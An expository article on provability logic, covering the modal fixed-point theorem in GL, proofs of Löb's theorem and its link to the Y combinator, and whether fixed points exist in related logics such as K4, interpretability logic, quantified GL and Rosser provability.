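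The values therefore settle by rank k, so we only need the rows for ranks 0 to k. The example has two boxed subformulas, so we could have stopped at rank 2. No smaller bound works for every equation. For instance, ¬□ᵏp has k boxed subformulas, and its fixed point ¬□ᵏ⊥ becomes true only at rank k.

### Truth and provability

The fixed point's settled value, like that of any letterless sentence, is also the truth value of the corresponding arithmetical sentence. PA proves only truths, so every □ⁿ⊥ with n ≥ 1 is false of the natural numbers, and each is also false at all sufficiently high ranks. The fixed point combines finitely many of these sentences with ordinary connectives, so its value at high ranks is also its truth value.

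PA proves the fixed point H, however, exactly when H is true at every rank. Löb's theorem explains why a single failure rules out a proof. Suppose H is false at some rank n. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ fails only at rank n, so GL proves

H → (□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥).

If PA proved H, it would also prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, which means that □ⁿ⊥ holds if PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □ⁿ⊥, which is false. So PA does not prove H.

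We can now read off the status of each of these sentences:

| Equation | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 or higher | Truth value | In PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | true | provable |
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | true | undecided |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | false | undecided |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | false | false | false | false | refutable |
| p ↔ (□p → □¬p) | true | false | true | true | undecided |

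A sentence S that satisfies the last equation is true but unprovable. It is equivalent to "if PA proves S, then PA refutes S", which resembles Rosser's sentence without the comparison between the Gödel numbers of the proofs. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Rosser's sentence. Without the comparison, consistency is not enough to show that PA does not prove S, because at rank 1 □⊥ is false and □p is true.

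### How hard is the calculation?

The table for an equation without other letters has at most k + 1 rows and a column for each subformula, so a computer can fill it in quickly. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is much harder. As Pakhomov (2013) notes in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, this problem is PSPACE-complete, even for formulas with only one letter. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for one.

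The problem does have a polynomial-time algorithm for letterless formulas, because their value in GL depends only on rank. By contrast, Bou and Joosten (2020) point out in *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* that in K, the basic modal logic without Löb's axiom, the problem is PSPACE-complete even for letterless formulas. Pakhomov proved that the letterless problem is also PSPACE-complete for Japaridze's logic GLP, which extends GL with infinitely many provability operators of increasing strength, but that it takes only polynomial time for formulas restricted to any fixed finite number of these operators.

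A single letter is therefore enough to make GL hard to decide, yet we can solve p ↔ A(p) quickly when p is its only letter, because the equation permits only one pattern of values for p across a branching model. In an arbitrary formula, p can have any pattern, and a decision procedure has to account for all of them.

### How large can a fixed point be?

The table also keeps the solution short. Since the values settle by rank k, at most k ranks can differ from the settled value, and the formula that describes them is at most about k² long.

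With other letters, the formulas can grow much faster. Reidhaar-Olson's construction turns an equation with k boxes into k equations with k − 1 boxes, each into k − 1 smaller ones, and so on. Many of these equations are the same, because each depends only on which boxes we have replaced with ⊤. There are at most 2ᵏ different ones, so storing each solution once keeps the growth no worse than exponential.

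Computing fixed points by interpolation has a similar limit. *The Size of Interpolants in Modal Logics* (ten Cate, Kuijer and Wolter, 2025) reports that every provable implication in GL has an intermediate formula of at most exponential size, counting repeated subformulas once, and that some implications need one that large. Since we can obtain a fixed point as the intermediate formula of a suitable implication, every equation has a fixed point of at most exponential size. But the implications that need such large formulas may not come from fixed-point equations, so they don't show that any fixed point has to be this large.

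For systems of equations, exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable if we write the solution out in full. Férnandez-Duque and Iliev (2017), in *Succinctness in subsystems of the spatial mu-calculus*, proved that removing nested fixed-point operators can make a formula exponentially longer, even if we only require the two formulas to agree on finite models of GL. We can write their example as a system of n short equations:

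- x₁ ↔ (q₁ ∨ ◇x₁)
- xᵢ₊₁ ↔ ((qᵢ₊₁ ∧ xᵢ) ∨ ◇xᵢ₊₁), for i = 1, …, n − 1

Every cycle of dependence passes through a ◇, so the system has a unique solution. The solution for x₁ is q₁ ∨ ◇q₁. For each later letter, if F is the solution for xᵢ, then the solution for xᵢ₊₁ is

(qᵢ₊₁ ∧ F) ∨ ◇(qᵢ₊₁ ∧ F).

This contains F twice, so the length at least doubles at each step. Fernández-Duque and Iliev showed that any equivalent formula built from letters, negated letters, ∧, ∨, □ and ◇ has at least 2ⁿ symbols. They proved this with a game in which one player tries to build a short formula that separates two sets of models, and the other tries to prevent it. However, if we store repeated parts only once, the solution grows only in proportion to n. The example uses a new letter in each equation, and it does not show how large the fixed point of a single equation has to be.

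### Fixed points in a proof assistant

Saitou and Noguchi proved the fixed-point theorem in Lean, including the uniqueness of the solution. Their proof uses interpolation and a sequent calculus for GL by Sambin and Silvio Valentini. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that if all the formulas in Γ hold, at least one formula in Δ holds. A derivation is a tree of sequents that starts from trivial ones such as A ⇒ A and ends with the sequent to be proved. The rule for the box contains Löb's axiom in a different form. To derive □A from boxed assumptions, it is enough to derive A from □A and those assumptions, both with and without their boxes.

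Given a derivation tree for an implication, one can work from the leaves to the root and construct an intermediate formula at each step. Lean can therefore calculate a fixed point from the tree. But it cannot find the tree automatically in this development, so the user has to enter it by hand. If the user proves the implication another way, for example with Kripke models, Lean accepts the theorem but has no tree from which to calculate the fixed point.

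Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi had already written an automatic prover for GL in another proof assistant, HOL Light. It uses a labelled calculus, in which each formula carries the name of a world. According to Saitou and Noguchi, it seems to be an open question whether one can extract intermediate formulas from derivations in this calculus, so this kind of prover does not directly provide what their method needs.

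In an earlier Lean development, Gignoux used Kripke models to prove a special case of the fixed-point theorem, for formulas of the form □A and ◇A. Gignoux then used this result to prove interpolation for GL, whereas Saitou and Noguchi derive fixed points from interpolation. Gignoux's intermediate formulas come from a function that Lean cannot run.

The boxed case is still the core of the theorem because the general case reduces to it. *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability* (2018) uses the same reduction for a family of related logics, but in most of them the fixed point of a boxed formula □B(p) is generally more complicated than □B(⊤), the fixed point in GL.

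## How are fixed points and Löb's theorem connected?

GL has Löb's theorem as an axiom, and our proofs of the modal fixed-point theorem used it. The proof of Löb's theorem itself uses a self-referential sentence. This isn't circular, because the sentence comes from the diagonal lemma, whose proof uses no facts about provability.

### The Löb sentence

The proof adapts the argument of Curry's paradox. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose X is true. Then Santa Claus exists if X is true, and we have supposed that X is true, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists. This statement is X itself, so X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

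PA has no truth predicate, so it cannot express X. It can express the version with "provable" in place of "true", and the Open Logic Project (2026) presents the proof of Löb's theorem as this version of the argument. One step no longer works. If X is provable, it follows only that "Santa Claus exists" is provable, not that Santa Claus exists. The assumption of Löb's theorem, that PA proves □S → S, fills the gap. (We write □S for Prov(⌜S⌝) from here on.)

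**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □S → S, then PA ⊢ S.

*Proof.* The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Prov(x) → S, gives a sentence L, the Löb sentence. PA proves each of these lines:

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → S) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → S)) | line 1 and condition 1 (necessitation) |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → S) | line 2 and condition 2 (distribution) |
| 4 | □(□L → S) → (□□L → □S) | condition 2 |
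| 5 | □L → □□L | condition 3 |
| 6 | □L → □S | lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □S → S | assumption |
| 8 | □L → S | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □L | line 9 and condition 1 |
| 11 | S | lines 8 and 10 ∎ |

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* gives the same argument for any predicate that satisfies the three conditions, in any axiomatizable theory that extends a minimal arithmetic. The first six lines don't use the assumption about S. In *Löb's Lemma*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommends proving what these lines establish as a separate result to make the theorem easier to follow.

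Löb's answer to Henkin's question follows at once. If PA proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, so it proves H.

This special case implies the whole theorem. Suppose PA proves □S → S. By conditions 1 and 2, it also proves □□S → □S, and by condition 3 it proves □S → □□S. So PA proves that □S is equivalent to its own provability. If PA proves every such sentence, it proves □S and so, by the assumption, S.

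### The internal form

PA can also prove Löb's theorem as an implication:

□(□S → S) → □S.

We can't prove this by assuming □S → S inside PA and repeating lines 7 to 11. Line 10 applies necessitation to L, but necessitation is allowed only for theorems, and L would now depend on an assumption. As the discussion of *Löb's Lemma* explains, if PA with an extra axiom X proves Y, then PA proves that PA with X proves Y. It doesn't follow that PA with X proves that PA alone proves Y.

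Instead, we continue from line 6 and apply necessitation only to theorems:

- (□S → S) → (□L → S), by line 6
- (□S → S) → L, by line 1
- □(□S → S) → □L, by necessitation and distribution
- □(□S → S) → □S, by line 6 again ∎

The second of these steps is half of an equivalence we have already seen, since □q → q is the solution of p ↔ (□p → q). Replacing L with □S → S in line 6 gives the internal form of Löb's theorem.

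Onoprienko and Vereshchagin (2026), in *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions*, describe this derivation as standard and use a similar one to prove a constructive version, in which an algorithm turns any proof of □S → S into a proof of S. One can also find such an algorithm by checking that a computer could carry out every step of the usual proof, but their formal derivation gives it directly.

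### From fixed points to Löb's axiom and back

Apart from line 1, the proof of the internal form used only propositional logic, necessitation, distribution and □A → □□A. These are exactly the principles of the modal logic K4, which is GL with □A → □□A in place of Löb's axiom. So if we add a fixed point of □p → q to K4, we can derive Löb's axiom for q.

K4 by itself has no such fixed point. Its models are transitive, like those of GL, but a world may be accessible from itself. In a model with only one world, accessible from itself, where q is false, □p has the same truth value as p. The equation p ↔ (□p → q) then reduces to p ↔ ¬p, which no p can satisfy.

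Smoryński extended K4 with a new symbol for each modalized formula A(p) and an axiom stating that the symbol is a fixed point, meaning that it solves p ↔ A(p). As Ghari (2014) reports in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics*, Smoryński showed that this system and GL prove the same ordinary modal formulas. The new system proves everything GL proves because it proves Löb's axiom. Conversely, the modal fixed-point theorem gives a GL formula for each new symbol, and replacing the symbols with these formulas turns any proof in the new system into a GL proof.

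Löb's axiom is itself a statement about a fixed point. The converse implication, □q → □(□q → q), needs only necessitation and distribution, so the axiom amounts to

□q ↔ □(□q → q).

So □q is a fixed point of □(p → q). Adopting the axiom in GL amounts to assuming the solution of one modalized equation, and the solutions of all the others follow.

Visser and Litak proved that in an intuitionistic logic with the extra principle A → □A, adding fixed points as new symbols yields the stronger principle (□A → A) → A. Necessitation applies only to theorems, but the extra principle lets us put a box in front of an assumption as well.

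The derivation of Löb's axiom also depends on a rule of ordinary logic that lets us use an assumption more than once. To reach line 6, we use the assumption □L twice, in lines 3 and 5. Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2016), in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, constructed a version of K4 that doesn't allow this. Their logic has a fixed point for every modalized formula, but it does not prove its Henkin sentences, so Löb's theorem fails. It also has infinitely many Henkin sentences, no two of them provably equivalent, and the same is true of its Gödel sentences. Conversely, Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026), in *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*, found a structure that satisfies an abstract form of Löb's theorem but has no Gödel sentence.

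### Löb's theorem and the Y combinator

The proof of Löb's theorem closely resembles the Y combinator, a device for writing recursive programs in the lambda calculus, where programs can take other programs as input. For any program f, it produces a value Y(f) such that Y(f) = f(Y(f)):

- g(s) := f(s(s))
- Y(f) := g(g)

By the definition of g, g(g) is f(g(g)), as required.

We can compare the Y combinator with a proof using the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats sentences as types and proofs as programs. A proof of A → B is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The Y combinator would then be a proof of (A → A) → A. Since A → A is trivial, this would prove every sentence A. The problem is that s(s) applies the program s to itself, so the type of s would have to be a sentence X equivalent to X → A, the same sentence used in Curry's paradox.

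Löb's theorem adds a layer of quotation. Let □A be the type of source codes of programs of type A. The assumption □S → S is then a program f that takes the source code of a proof of S and returns a proof of S. We define

- g(s) := f(s(⌜s⌝))
- Löb(f) := g(⌜g⌝)

Here s is the source code of a program of type L, and s(⌜s⌝) is the source code for running that program on its own source code. The parts of this program match the lines of the proof:

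| Y combinator | Löb's theorem | Lines of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| s(s) | s(⌜s⌝) | 6 |
| f(s(s)) | f(s(⌜s⌝)) | 8 |
| g | g | 9 |
| g(g) | g(⌜g⌝) | 10 and 11 |

The letter s occurs twice in s(⌜s⌝), which corresponds to the double use of □L.

Krishnaswami (2016), in *Löb's theorem is almost Y combinator*, wrote both programs in a typed language and found that they become identical if we erase the boxes. The language allows a type to refer to itself only under a box, for the same reason that the modal fixed-point theorem requires modalized formulas. Krishnaswami had not proved that the language is consistent, so the blog post shows that the two programs closely match but does not give a new proof of Löb's theorem.

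The diagonal lemma similarly applies a formula to its own quotation to get a sentence, while Löb's theorem applies a proof to its own quotation to get another proof. Löb's theorem needs the diagonal lemma first, because the lemma supplies the sentence L, without which the program g has no type. *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (2026) describes a similar construction in category theory and credits it to Ramesh. A general fixed-point theorem there requires a certain kind of surjection, which one can obtain by first applying the same theorem in a different setting.

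The quotation also prevents the paradox. A program of type □A → A is an interpreter, since it takes source code and returns the result of running it. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *Löb's Theorem* that if Löb's theorem holds for a language in which every program halts, that language cannot have an interpreter for itself at every type. Löb's theorem would turn an interpreter for ⊥ into a program of type ⊥, which is a proof of a contradiction. Every program in the language Fω halts, and Fω has a self-interpreter, but it has no separate code for types, so the argument does not apply.

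Gross and colleagues also use Python to illustrate the difference between truth and provability. A quine-like program can build the sentence "If this sentence is provable, then X", because it only has to insert the sentence's text under □. To build "If this sentence is true, then X", the program would have to evaluate that text, which would require evaluating the same text again, so it would never halt.

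### Can a proof refer to itself?

In *Open technical problem*, Critch asked for a "Quinean" proof of Löb's theorem, one that refers to itself and doesn't need the Löb sentence. Critch wanted more people to understand the theorem because it shows how agents can reason about each other without simulating each other. The Löb sentence seemed to be the main obstacle. People often read documents that refer to themselves, but they rarely come across single sentences that do. The new proof would go roughly like this:

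1. This proof is a proof of S.
2. So S is provable.
3. If S is provable, then S.
4. So S.

Line 3 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, and line 1 is the hard part. Critch compared the proof to a quine, because line 1 would contain a compressed copy of the proof, just as the string in a quine is a compressed copy of the program.

A commenter objected that this proof already assumes Löb's theorem. If line 1 checked every step of the proof, the proof would need at least one step for each of its own steps, plus a few more, so it would be infinitely long. Line 1 therefore has to refer to the proof indirectly, and the commenter argued that it can at best refer to a different proof of S. Similarly, Y(f) and f(Y(f)) have the same value but are different expressions. To get this other proof, we need a Y combinator that works with quotations, which is Löb's theorem.

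Critch's example shows how the circularity can arise. Let n encode the usual proof of S by Löb's theorem. We can check that n encodes a proof of S, conclude that S is provable, and then use the assumption to conclude S. This proof is valid, but another commenter noted that readers would have to understand the usual proof first.

Critch agreed that a Quinean proof would need the machinery of the diagonal lemma, and more machinery to let the proof check itself, but wanted to apply this machinery to a proof rather than a sentence. Critch expected to agree with sceptics that the result would be harder and less efficient than the usual proof. It would still be worth having for people who find self-referential documents more intuitive.

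The objection is a convincing argument that a Quinean proof would not be simpler once we wrote out all its steps, but it does not show that no such proof exists. Even the usual proof refers to part of itself, since g(⌜g⌝) applies the proof of L to its own quotation. James Payor found a related lemma whose proof needs no self-referential sentence, but the lemma starts from a different assumption.

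Another commenter suggested that Gross and colleagues had already found a Quinean proof. They had checked three versions of Löb's theorem in the proof assistant Agda, where □X is the type of syntax trees for programs of type X:

- The shortest version adds Löb's theorem to a small language as a basic construct. Twelve lines of code show that the result is consistent, and the same method extends to richer languages if we can interpret each construct without examining how its parts were built.
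- A longer version, of about a hundred lines, assumes that the language has quines for types. For any property φ of quoted types, there is a type equivalent to φ applied to its own quotation. Taking "□v → X" as the property of v gives the Löb sentence, and the rest of the proof follows the usual steps.
- The remaining version constructs the quine from a function that adds a level of quotation, like `%r` in our Python examples. The difficulty is that the template has a gap for a quoted template, which has a gap of its own, and so on, so its type would be infinitely long. Gross and colleagues avoid this by hiding the type of the template and checking it when the program unpacks the template.

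None of these is the proof Critch wanted. The shortest version assumes Löb's theorem, and the other two construct the Löb sentence. As Critch pointed out in reply, those two use quining to build a sentence that refers to itself, not a proof that refers to itself.

The Agda versions also treat quotation as a built-in operation, whereas in arithmetic we have to construct it from numbers. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, checked a version without this shortcut in the proof assistant Isabelle. It uses a provability predicate for a theory of finite sets instead of PA, taken from Lawrence Paulson's earlier formal proof of the incompleteness theorems.

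## In which theories and logics do fixed points exist?

The modal fixed-point theorem depends on Löb's axiom, on a provability predicate that satisfies all three derivability conditions, and on a modal language without quantifiers. If we change any of these, some equations may lose their solution or gain additional solutions.

### K4 and the world that sees itself

K4 keeps □A → □□A but drops Löb's axiom. As van Benthem showed in *Modal Frame Correspondences Generalized* (2005), the K4 axiom requires only that the relation between worlds be transitive. Löb's axiom also rules out infinite sequences of worlds in which each world sees the next. A world w that sees itself produces such a sequence (w, w, w, …), so K4 allows it but GL does not.

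We already used a world that sees only itself to show that p ↔ (□p → q) has no solution in K4. Substituting ⊥ for q gives the Gödel equation p ↔ ¬□p, so the same world refutes every candidate solution of that equation too. Uniqueness also fails in K4, because p ↔ □p holds at this world whether p is true or false.

As we saw, adding fixed points to K4 lets us derive Löb's axiom. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* proves a version of this for algebras, whose elements represent sentences. An algebra that satisfies the laws of K4 also satisfies Löb's axiom exactly when every modalized equation has a solution in it, including equations that contain particular elements of the algebra. The result holds even without the law of excluded middle.

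### Sacchetti's logics

If we drop transitivity and keep the ban on infinite sequences, the equation still determines p one level at a time, but there may be no formula that defines the resulting pattern. Suppose the worlds are the natural numbers, where the only world accessible from each n > 0 is n − 1 and none is accessible from 0. The Gödel equation makes p false at 0, true at 1, false at 2, and so on. The value of a letterless formula with d nested boxes depends only on worlds at most d steps down, so it is the same at every number from d upwards, and the formula cannot define the odd numbers.

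Sacchetti's logics assume less than transitivity but enough to recover the theorem. For each n ≥ 2, one of these logics replaces Löb's axiom with

□(□ⁿA → A) → □A.

If we replace A ∧ □A with A ∧ □ⁿA, the derivation of □A → □□A in GL now yields □A → □ⁿ⁺¹A. In a model, each world sees every world it can reach in n + 1 steps, but perhaps not every world it can reach in two.

Take n = 2, and let each natural number see the smaller numbers at an odd distance from it. The Gödel equation again makes p true at exactly the odd numbers. This time a formula defines them, because the odd numbers are the ones that see 0, and 0 is the only number that sees nothing. The formula is

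H := ¬□¬□⊥.

H also solves the equation in the logic itself. We have to show that □H is equivalent to ¬H, which is □¬□⊥. Since H implies ¬□⊥, □H implies □¬□⊥. For the converse, we first derive ¬□⊥ → (□□H → H). Suppose ¬□⊥, □□H and ¬H. From ¬H we get □□□¬□⊥, which is □□¬H. Together with □□H this gives □□⊥, and □□⊥ and □¬□⊥ give □⊥, which contradicts ¬□⊥. Necessitation and distribution now yield □¬□⊥ → □(□□H → H), and the axiom yields □¬□⊥ → □H. In GL, H is equivalent to the usual solution, ¬□⊥.

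Sacchetti proved that every modalized formula has a fixed point in these logics, but the proof used models and did not show how to construct it. *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability*, by Taishi Kurahashi and Yuya Okawa, gives a method that classifies the occurrences of p by the number of boxes around them, modulo n. The fixed points are also unique. Kurahashi had already shown that each of these logics is the exact logic of some nonstandard provability predicate.

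### Interpretability logic

Interpretability logic adds a two-place operator to GL. A ▷ B means that PA + A interprets PA + B: some translation of the language of arithmetic turns every theorem of PA + B into a theorem of PA + A. Visser and de Jongh (1992), in *Explicit fixed points in interpretability logic*, extended the fixed-point theorem to this language, where p may lie under □ or ▷. The new case is the equation

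p ↔ (A(p) ▷ B(p)),

and a solution is A(⊤) ▷ B(□¬A(⊤)).

The reason is that the basic interpretability logic, IL, lets us replace C ▷ D with (C ∧ □¬C) ▷ (D ∧ □¬D). So to evaluate the left side we only need to know p where □¬A(p) holds, and to evaluate the right side we only need to know p where □¬B(p) holds.

- If □¬A(p) holds, then PA + A(p) is inconsistent and interprets everything. So p is true, and we can put ⊤ for p in A(p).
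- If □¬B(p) holds, then A(p) ▷ B(p) holds exactly when □¬A(p) does, because a consistent theory cannot interpret an inconsistent one. So p satisfies p ↔ □¬A(p), whose solution is □¬A(⊤), and we put this for p in B(p).

The formula includes the GL fixed point for □C(p) as a special case. Since □C(p) is equivalent to ¬C(p) ▷ ⊥, the formula gives □C(⊤), as in GL. The uniqueness proof also carries over, since provably equivalent sentences interpret the same theories.

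### Intuitionistic provability logic

Intuitionistic logic does not assume the law of excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A. Our proofs of existence by elimination and of uniqueness do not use that law, so both work for the intuitionistic version of GL. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* also gives a constructive fixed-point theorem for this logic.

The theorem becomes simpler if we add the principle A → □A, which together with Löb's axiom yields (□A → A) → A. Then A(⊤) is a fixed point of every modalized A(p), not only of those that begin with a box. Let H be A(⊤). If H holds, so does □H, and we can replace ⊤ with H inside the boxes to get A(H). Conversely, if A(H) holds, then assuming □H we can replace H with ⊤ inside the boxes to get H. So □H → H holds, and the strengthened Löb principle gives H. De Jongh and Visser called this logic a "Kindergarten Theory" because the standard results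 have simple versions in it. In classical logic the added principle would make □⊥ a theorem.

### Two provability operators

A bimodal provability logic has a box for each of two theories. Let □₀A mean that a theory T proves A and □₁A that a theory S does. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2026), in *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics*, treat three such logics:

- CS has Löb's axiom for each box, and each theory can verify the other's proofs: □ⱼA → □ᵢ□ⱼA.
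- CSM adds □₀A → □₁A, so S proves everything that T proves.
- ER adds □₁(□₀A → A) to CS, so S proves that T's theorems hold.

In all three logics, □ᵢB(⊤) is a fixed point of □ᵢB(p), by almost the same proof as in GL. The proof needs □ᵢB(⊤) to imply its own provability in both theories, because p may lie under either box in B(p), and the axiom □ⱼA → □ᵢ□ⱼA ensures that it does. Elimination then extends the result to formulas with several boxes. Uniqueness also holds, because Löb's axiom applies to the combined operator □₀A ∧ □₁A.

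A logic can have fixed points without being complete for its Kripke frames, and ER is an example. In any frame for ER, a world reachable through the relation for □₁ would have to be related to itself by the relation for □₀, which Löb's axiom forbids. So □₁⊥ is true at every world in every frame for ER, although ER does not prove it. The fixed-point proof still works because it uses only the axioms.

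### Infinitely long formulas

In *Infinitary provability logic*, Mojtahedi, Pakhomov and Soldà (2026) allow conjunctions and disjunctions of countably many formulas. They replace PA with set theories whose sentences can also be infinitely long, and prove versions of the diagonal lemma, the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem for these theories. They leave open whether the natural axioms for infinitary GL prove every formula that is true in all the corresponding Kripke models.

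One example extends Löb's theorem to an infinite list of sentences. Suppose that □pₙ₊₁ → pₙ is provable for every n. Then p₀ is provable, although no sentence on the list leads back to itself. To prove this, let q be the conjunction of all the pₙ. If q is provable, every pₙ₊₁ is provable, so every pₙ holds, and therefore q holds. Löb's axiom for q then gives □q.

The uniqueness proof and the fixed point □B(⊤) carry over to infinitary GL. Elimination also carries over, as long as p occurs inside only finitely many different boxed formulas. If there are infinitely many, removing them one at a time never finishes, so the proof for GL does not cover that case.

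### Quantifiers

Quantified provability logic, QGL, adds predicates and the quantifiers ∀ and ∃ to GL. Montagna (1984), in *The Predicate Modal Logic of Provability*, proved that the fixed-point theorem fails there, using the formula ∀u∃v□(p → P(u, v)). Smoryński (1987), in *Quantified modal logic and self-reference*, found a simpler counterexample:

p ↔ ∀u□(p → P(u)).

Iwata and Kurahashi (2019), in *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics*, describe a model whose worlds are the natural numbers. The worlds accessible from n are the numbers smaller than n. The objects at world n are the numbers from n upwards, so more objects exist at lower worlds. P(m) is true at world n unless m = n + 1.

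At world 0 the right side of the equation is true, since 0 sees nothing. At a later world n, the right side is false only if n sees a world k where p is true and P(k + 1) is false, and the object k + 1 exists at n. That object exists at n only if k + 1 ≥ n, so k must be n − 1. Hence p is true at n exactly when it is false at n − 1, which makes p true at exactly the even numbers. But every sentence of QGL whose only predicate is P is either true at only finitely many worlds of this model or false at only finitely many, so none defines the even numbers, and the equation has no solution in QGL.

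Without quantifiers, we cannot single out the world immediately below a given world in a transitive model. Here the choice of objects makes this possible, much as counting did in de Jongh's example with MOST. The proof for GL also relied on a boxed formula that is true at one world also being true at every world below it. But ∀u□(p → P(u)) is true at world 2 and false at world 1, where the additional object 1 exists.

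Similarly, PA does not prove every instance of the Barcan formula, ∀u□A(u) → □∀uA(u). PA proves that, for each number, it can prove that the number does not code a proof of ⊥, but it does not prove its own consistency. Montagna left open whether adding the Barcan formula to QGL would restore the fixed-point theorem. It would at least remove Smoryński's counterexample, because we could then move the box in front of the quantifier and solve the equation with □∀uP(u).

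Solutions are still unique in QGL, in the sense that any two solutions of a modalized equation are provably equivalent. In PA, the equations always have solutions by the diagonal lemma. However, a self-referential sentence of arithmetic cannot always be turned into a modal formula without self-reference.

Fixed points exist again if we add the axiom □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, which limits chains to n steps. We can then solve p ↔ A(p) by starting with ⊤ and applying A n + 1 times. The first application gives the right value at worlds that see nothing, the second also at the worlds one step up, and so on. The number of applications depends on n, however. Iwata and Kurahashi proved that each frame of finite height has its own fixed points, but that no single formula works for all of them, even if every frame and every domain of objects is finite. They also showed that Boolean combinations of Σ-formulas have fixed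 points in QGL. A Σ-formula, such as ∃u□(p → P(u)), that is true at a world stays true at every world it sees, because the objects that exist at the first world also exist at the others.

### Rosser's predicate

So far □ has stood for a predicate that obeys the derivability conditions or similar ones. Rosser's predicate, Provᴿ(x), means that x has a proof and that no proof of ¬x has a smaller Gödel number. Since PA is consistent, this predicate holds of exactly the theorems of PA. Yet PA proves ¬Provᴿ(⌜⊥⌝), because ¬⊥ has a proof with some Gödel number k, and PA proves that none of the finitely many numbers below k encodes a proof of ⊥.

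The second incompleteness theorem therefore fails for Provᴿ, so Provᴿ must violate one of the conditions used to prove that theorem. Necessitation still holds. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) notes that no Rosser predicate satisfies both distribution and condition 3.

The diagonal lemma doesn't depend on these conditions, so every equation still has a solution in arithmetic. But the solutions from GL can be wrong. For example, GL solves p ↔ ¬□p with ¬□⊥, which is a theorem of PA when □ is read as Provᴿ, whereas Rosser's sentence is undecided. The equation p ↔ □p has at least two solutions, ⊤ and ⊥, because PA proves Provᴿ(⌜⊤⌝) and refutes Provᴿ(⌜⊥⌝). Whether it also has undecided solutions depends on the version of the predicate, according to *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020).

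Whether Rosser's own equation, p ↔ ¬□p, has a unique solution also depends on the predicate. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay proved in 1979 that there are two ordinary provability predicates, P and Q, such that all the Rosser sentences based on P are provably equivalent, but those based on Q are not. Aguilera (2021) points out in *881* that both P and Q can be chosen to satisfy distribution and to verify their own proofs. The derivability conditions for the underlying predicate therefore don't settle whether the solution is unique, and the order of the proofs also matters.

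Guaspari and Solovay extended the modal language to study the order of proofs. In their notation, □A ≺ □B means that A has a proof smaller than any proof of B. Sasaki and Ohama (2003) use the same notation in *The provability logic R− introduced by Guaspari and Solovay*. The uniqueness proof for GL fails at its first step in this language. If p and q are provably equivalent, then □p and □q have the same truth value, but the first proof of p may come early and the first proof of q late. So □p ≺ □¬p and □q ≺ □¬q can have different truth values.

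As far as Aguilera knew in 2021, the question was still open for the usual proof predicate. Solovay, who helped prove the 1979 result, said in *Rosser sentences*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, that the result sheds no light on "natural" Rosser sentences and that he had no idea how to define "natural". The answer was unknown even for the precise coding and proof system of Kleene's textbook.

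### Normalized proofs

A normalized proof has no detours, which are steps where a lemma is proved only to be eliminated later. In many proof systems, a normalization theorem lets us turn every proof into a normalized one. The same sentences are then provable with normalized proofs as with arbitrary proofs, but the theory may be unable to prove this.

Modus ponens joins normalized proofs of A → B and of A into a proof of B, but this proof takes a detour through A. To conclude that B has a normalized proof, the theory must prove that such detours can always be removed. In some systems, including suitable versions of second-order arithmetic, it is easy to check that ⊥ has no normalized proof. If such a theory could prove its own normalization theorem, it would prove its own consistency, contrary to the second incompleteness theorem.

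Distribution over implication is therefore true of normalized provability in these systems, but the theory does not prove every instance of it. The other two conditions still hold, since the theory can check any given normalized proof by calculation. As with Rosser's predicate, ¬□⊥ is a theorem, so it no longer solves the Gödel equation. The diagonal lemma still provides a solution, but GL's proof that the solution is unique does not apply.

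### Abstract provability structures

Fixed points can also fail to exist when we remove logical connectives. *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (2023) considers formulas that have conjunction and ◇ but no negation or implication. None of these formulas implies one with more nested ◇'s. If H were a fixed point of a formula A(p) with p under a ◇, H would have to imply A(H), which has more nested ◇'s than H. So A(p) has no fixed point.

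Lev Beklemishev and Daniyar Shamkanov's abstract provability structures also lack implication, but they have a second operator, ⊠, for refutability. The elements of a structure play the part of sentences, and x ≤ y means that y is derivable from x. In GL, ⊠A would be □¬A, and ⊠⊤ would be □⊥. Kumasaka and Kurahashi assume the following conditions:

1. If x ≤ y, then □x ≤ □y and ⊠y ≤ ⊠x.
2. ⊤ ≤ ⊠⊥.
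3. If x ≤ □y and x ≤ ⊠y, then x ≤ ⊠⊤.
4. ⊠x ≤ □⊠x.
5. x ≤ ⊤.

A term such as ⊠□⊠v applies a string of □'s and ⊠'s to a variable v. A fixed point of a term is an element that the term maps to itself. Every term without ⊠ has ⊤ as a fixed point.

**Terms with two ⊠'s.** Every term of the form □ᵏ⊠□ᵐ⊠□ⁿv has a fixed point in every structure:

- □ᵏ⊠⊤, if m ≥ n + k
- □ᵏ⊠□ᵐ⊠⊤, if m < n + k

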